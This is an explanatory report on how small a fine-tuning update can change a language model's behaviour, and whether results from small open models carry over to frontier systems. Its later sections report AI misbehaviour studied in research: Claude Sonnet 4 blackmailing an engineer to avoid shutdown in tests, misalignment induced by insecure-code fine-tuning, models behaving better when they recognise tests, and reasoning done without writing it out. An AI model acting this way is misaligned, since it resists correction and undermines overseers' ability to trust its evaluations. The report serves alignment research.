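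The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could partly explain the drop in complexity. To check this, they repeated the comparison on English-to-French translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They plot these results but don't state how much the complexity fell, so the results provide weaker support than the GSM8K and IFEval figures. The general claim that post-training reduces the complexity of all later adaptation therefore needs more evidence.

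### Where an update works best

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same.

Feed-forward matrices now look like a better place for adapters than attention matrices. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters on their small model. Those on feed-forward matrices stored 3.06 bits of random data per parameter, 1.5 times the 2.03 bits stored by those on attention matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, with rank chosen to give about 400,000 parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, more than four times the attention adapter's 0.53. That ratio depends on the training settings. At three times the learning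 rate, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.29 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored nothing.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter has an advantage because it changes the model's internal state directly at the position where the model makes its prediction. An attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions.

The difference also appears with ordinary training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 adapter on attention with a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices. Each had about 250 million parameters, but the attention adapter learned clearly worse. Adding attention to a feed-forward adapter didn't improve it further. Attention-only adapters also did worse in RL on mathematics problems. A parameter count from an attention-only experiment may therefore overstate how many parameters a task needs.

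### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, these are about 30 billion and about 3 billion.

An adapter for a mixture-of-experts model also has two sizes, its total parameters and the parameters active at a time. Thinking Machines gave each expert in this model its own adapter and divided the chosen rank by eight, the number of experts active at a time. This kept the ratio of adapter parameters to model parameters the same in the expert layers as in the other layers. Feed-forward adapters again did better than attention-only ones.

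Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token. With a rank-1 adapter on every expert, only a sixteenth of the expert adapters' parameters affect any one token, but all of them count towards the update size. Raschka warns in a guide to placing LoRA adapters that adapting every matrix in such a model can produce a much larger adapter than expected. TinyLoRA would have a similar problem if it trained one number per matrix, because 128 experts have 128 times as many matrices as one feed-forward network of the same design.

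Kane and colleagues could separate a known behaviour from the controls by training 5% of an adapter, both in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and in Gemma3-27b, a dense model. Gemma needed at least 25% of the adapter to learn its control behaviours comparably well. The behaviours were different in the two models, so the shared 5% figure doesn't show that both architectures are equally easy to change.

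### Adapters on random networks

The frozen model affects how much an adapter can store, but not always because of what the model has learned. After 16,000 steps, rank-1 adapters had stored 1.32 bits per parameter on Pythia-410M and 2.22 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is close in size. Both figures were still rising.

Tan and colleagues tested adapters on a network with random weights. The adapters stored little until training could also adjust one extra number that scaled the output scores. Without that number, a token's score could only reach about 3.8 while the other 2,047 tokens' scores stayed near zero. The favoured token's probability was then no more than about 2%, so an adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits.

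With the extra number, all five kinds of adapter tested stored more per parameter on the random network than on the pretrained one. The difference was 31% for attention-only adapters and 2–7% for the other four. One possible reason is that the pretrained model is biased towards real language, and an adapter has to undo that bias first.

Tan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hazan and colleagues in which adapters on frozen networks with random weights recovered most of the accuracy of full training. Those adapters had to supply the whole ability, because the frozen networks had learned nothing about the task. Pretraining the network doesn't increase an adapter's capacity, but it can greatly reduce how much information the adapter has to store.

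## Can results from small open models be carried over to frontier systems?

The general finding that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour carries over better than the exact numbers do. Training on a few thousand examples or a few million tokens has also changed the behaviour of large closed models. But the counts of parameters and bits come from open models much smaller than frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. Extending one such count to a model with a trillion parameters gives predictions ranging from about 50 trained parameters to far less than one. Another difficulty, reported by Anthropic and OpenAI, is that training can fix a model's score on one test without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

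### What small open models leave out

Most experiments that counted trained parameters or bits used models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and many tested only mathematics. Experiments that counted training examples used models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and also OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed.

Besides being larger, frontier systems go through much more post-training, which could make a further change easier or harder. After post-training, much shorter programs were enough to bring out school mathematics in Olmo3 and SmolLM3. But post-training may make good habits harder to remove. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, gave two OpenAI models the same fine-tuning on bad medical advice. One had been through RL that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to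 correction, and the other had been through no RL. The first kept far more of its good behaviour outside medicine. The comparison can't separate the effect of those rewards from the effect of RL in general, but frontier systems usually get both.

The order and content of earlier training also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values depending on the documents. A count of fine-tuning examples is therefore specific to a model and its training history, which is mostly secret for frontier systems.

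Developers also train frontier systems with RL on long tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps before it is scored. Short tests can miss faults that appear in these tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had not caught.

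Outsiders can't study most of this directly in frontier systems. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models by submitting examples through an interface, then use the resulting model. Customers can count the examples and tokens, but they can't inspect the update or choose which parameters to train. If the interface reports losses, they could also estimate excess description length.

### From two models to a trillion parameters

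Morris and colleagues suggest, based on a trend in the Qwen2.5 family, that models with around a trillion parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. They warn that their results in mathematics may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing.

Their scores for two models show how uncertain the suggestion is. The 3.09-billion-parameter model first reached 95% of its full fine-tuning score with 504 trained numbers, and the 7.62-billion-parameter model with 196. If the required number n falls as a power of model size N, then:

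n = 196 × (N / 7.62 billion)^(−s)

s = log(504/196) / log(7.62/3.09) ≈ 1.05

So the number falls slightly faster than model size rises. At a trillion parameters:

n = 196 × (1,000/7.62)^(−1.05) ≈ 1.2

A single number would then be about enough. But 504 and 196 are only the first sizes that passed. The next smaller updates tested had 252 and 49 numbers, so the true thresholds could lie anywhere between 252 and 504 for the smaller model and between 49 and 196 for the larger one. The prediction changes enormously within those ranges:

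| Target | Threshold at 3B | Threshold at 7B | Prediction at a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of full score, first sizes that passed | 504 | 196 | 1.2 |
| Same target, slowest possible fall | 252 | 196 | 50 |
| Same target, fastest possible fall | 504 | 49 | 0.0002 |
| 90% of the gain, first sizes that passed | 129,024 | 392 | 0.00000000001 |

The small errors grow because the two models are so close in size. The larger has 2.5 times as many parameters as the smaller, while a trillion-parameter model would have 131 times as many as the larger. On a logarithmic scale, the extrapolation covers more than five times the distance between the two points. A power law also fits any two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the relation is a power law.

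A predicted parameter count far below one can't be literally correct. It could mean that the model would reach the target without training, as the larger Qwen2.5 base models already do on school mathematics. A frontier system would pass such a test too, but that wouldn't show how easily it could learn something it doesn't yet do well.

Training only one number also has limits that a larger model can't remove. If every weight matrix shares one trained number, TinyLoRA can move the model only along one fixed random direction, and the number sets how far. For one number to serve many tasks, movement along that line would have to help with all of them. This is plausible for a change such as writing longer answers, which helps with many kinds of problem, but much less plausible for unrelated changes such as answering in French and refusing to give legal advice. A 16-bit number can also select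 among at most 65,536 versions of the model.

Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, so it isn't clear whether to put the total or the active parameter count into the formula. For a model with a trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active at a time, the same power law predicts 1.2 trained numbers from the total count and about 27 from the active count.

### What more sizes and tasks would add

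Testing a wider range of sizes would help much more than repeating the experiment on the same two models. The Qwen2.5 family runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If researchers measured the threshold at each end of that range to within a factor of 2, and a power law held, their prediction for a trillion parameters would be uncertain by a factor of about 4, compared with about 300,000 using the present two models. Testing sizes in between would show whether the thresholds follow a power law or level off at some minimum.

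The training settings would need to be comparable across update sizes. Morris and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, but *How Low Can You Go* replaces that search with a rule that divides the learning rate by the square root of the number of trained parameters. Each step moves every trained parameter by about the learning rate, so without the rule, the total change to a weight matrix would grow with that square root. With it, the change stays about the same at every update size. The paper applies the rule to Qwen2.5, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models, with updates from one trained parameter to tens of millions. Extending it across model sizes would take a further rule, because the same amount of change may matter less in a larger model.

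Testing small updates on other tasks matters at least as much as testing them on other model sizes. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) tested them on commonsense reasoning, using Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its method, SCALAR, trains a fixed number of values per weight matrix, whatever the matrix's dimensions. With 4,096 values per matrix, it came within 0.1 points of the best result on the 32-billion-parameter model while training about 1.8 million values, or 0.0056% of the model's parameters. That is a smaller share than in the 14-billion-parameter model but more values in total, because the larger model has more matrices. The paper didn't search for the smallest update that works, so a handful of values might still be enough for commonsense reasoning, but its results aren't evidence of that.

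*Ring-Zero* (2026) shows that RL is feasible on a trillion-parameter base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model learned much faster than smaller ones and reached better results. This supports the idea that large models are easier to change, but it concerns the speed of learning, not the size of the update, and a model can learn in few steps while all its parameters change. Repeating the run with TinyLoRA at several update sizes would test the prediction directly.

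### Evidence from very large and closed models

The clearest evidence from large models comes from fine-tuning that makes their behaviour worse. A few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to misalign DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, the last of which researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface.

For deliberate improvements, the most detailed figures come from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, a closed Anthropic model from 2025 that is now several generations old. In the company's tests, the model receives a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. SFT on different datasets gave these results:

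| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the tests, showing good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is between LIMA (0.75 million tokens) and s1 (4.7 million tokens) in size. So a useful change to a closed commercial model took about as much data as the well-known experiments on open models with 32 to 65 billion parameters. This is the best reason to think that the order of magnitude of data needed carries over, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

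But the number of tokens explains little of the result. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting added a lot of useful information that a count of examples doesn't measure. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge they lack systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

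A much larger dataset can have almost no lasting effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to reproduce a result from Tice and colleagues, outside researchers, on a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Tice and colleagues had found that training on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made models choose better actions, while training on documents about badly behaved ones made them choose worse ones. OpenAI trained one copy of its model on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another on the same amount of the bad ones. It then gave both copies the same training in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training.

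On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the two copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original work. On most tests of ordinary conversation, they scored about the same. On tasks where the model acted on its own, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a copy trained on neither set. Someone who judged the method only by the multiple-choice questions would have greatly overestimated its effect on conversation and autonomous tasks.

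Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents did survive RL. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Their documents also described Claude's intended character in detail, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios written by others. Whether a change lasts therefore depends on the later training and the content of the data, as well as the amount of data.

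### Changing a test score and changing conduct

Training Sonnet 4 on cases like the test improved its results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Training it on the 3 million tokens of advice did reduce misbehaviour on the audit, even though no example put the AI itself in a dilemma. Anthropic also trained the production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

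Later models still have this problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some of the apparent improvement may also come from models recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. If a small open model rarely recognises tests, its scores may reflect its normal behaviour better than a frontier model's do.

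Reading a frontier model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Passing a test and behaving well in everyday use are different tasks, each with its own task complexity. A program that makes a model behave well everywhere would also make it pass the test, so the shortest program for good conduct is at least as long as the shortest one for the test. A short program that passes the test doesn't set an upper limit on the length needed for good conduct, because it might contain little more than an instruction to refuse blackmail.

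In actual training, a broader change in behaviour doesn't necessarily take more data. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the smaller dataset produced the broader change. Most of the tokens in the larger one probably described details of the imagined situations, which didn't help elsewhere.

Scores on different alignment tests are also only weakly related. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how a series of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, ranked on many tests. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.11, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The tests do seem to share something, since the rankings had more common structure than chance would produce. But an improvement on one test is poor evidence of an improvement on another. This limits what can be concluded from Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which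 Claude designed training that improved the target benchmarks for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it tackled.

Broad improvements are possible, though. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's normal RL data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In another run, where the new data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

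In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this result from a closed laboratory on small open models, with mixed success. They reproduced the main findings on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 100 training steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 answers in all. Two other open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve. If so, the amount of training that works depends on how good the model already is, which differs between small and frontier models.

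### What each side could accept as a test

One good reason to expect the small-model results to carry over is that larger models learn more in pretraining, so fine-tuning has less to add. The results from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude are at least consistent with this. It would be surprising if a frontier system needed a million examples to pick up a habit that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from 1,000.

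Even if all of that is right, the numbers may not carry over to frontier systems. The smallest updates come from Qwen models on mathematics, where Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters. Most of the tests measured a single answer to a short question, but many of the changes developers care about concern conduct over long tasks. In OpenAI's experiment with 340 million tokens, an effect on simple tests mostly disappeared in realistic ones. These objections are stronger for exact counts and broad conduct than for simple habits such as answering in a particular language or format.

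The two sides would need different tests for parameter counts and for conduct:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model needs only a handful of trained parameters | Ten numbers recover 90% of the gain on several new tasks outside mathematics, where a good prompt does not | It needs as many as a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family |
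| A few million tokens can change a frontier model's conduct broadly | The change appears in long tasks that another team designs afterwards, and survives further RL on unrelated skills | The change appears only in situations like the training examples |

Researchers with enough computing power could run the first test on open-weight models today. To make it fair, they would have to choose tasks that the large model can't already do well and set the target before training. The second test needs a developer's cooperation, because outsiders can't repeat a closed model's later training.

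Limited-parameter fine-tuning could provide a partial check on closed models. Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their fine-tuning interfaces to support it, but leave open whether it would be practical for frontier audits. An auditor would choose what fraction of the adapter to train and see only the model's answers, so the weights could stay secret. A developer could plant a hidden behaviour in some copies of a frontier model and ask the auditor to tell them from the unaltered copies. This would directly measure which fraction best separates the two groups, for comparison with the 3–25% found in small models.
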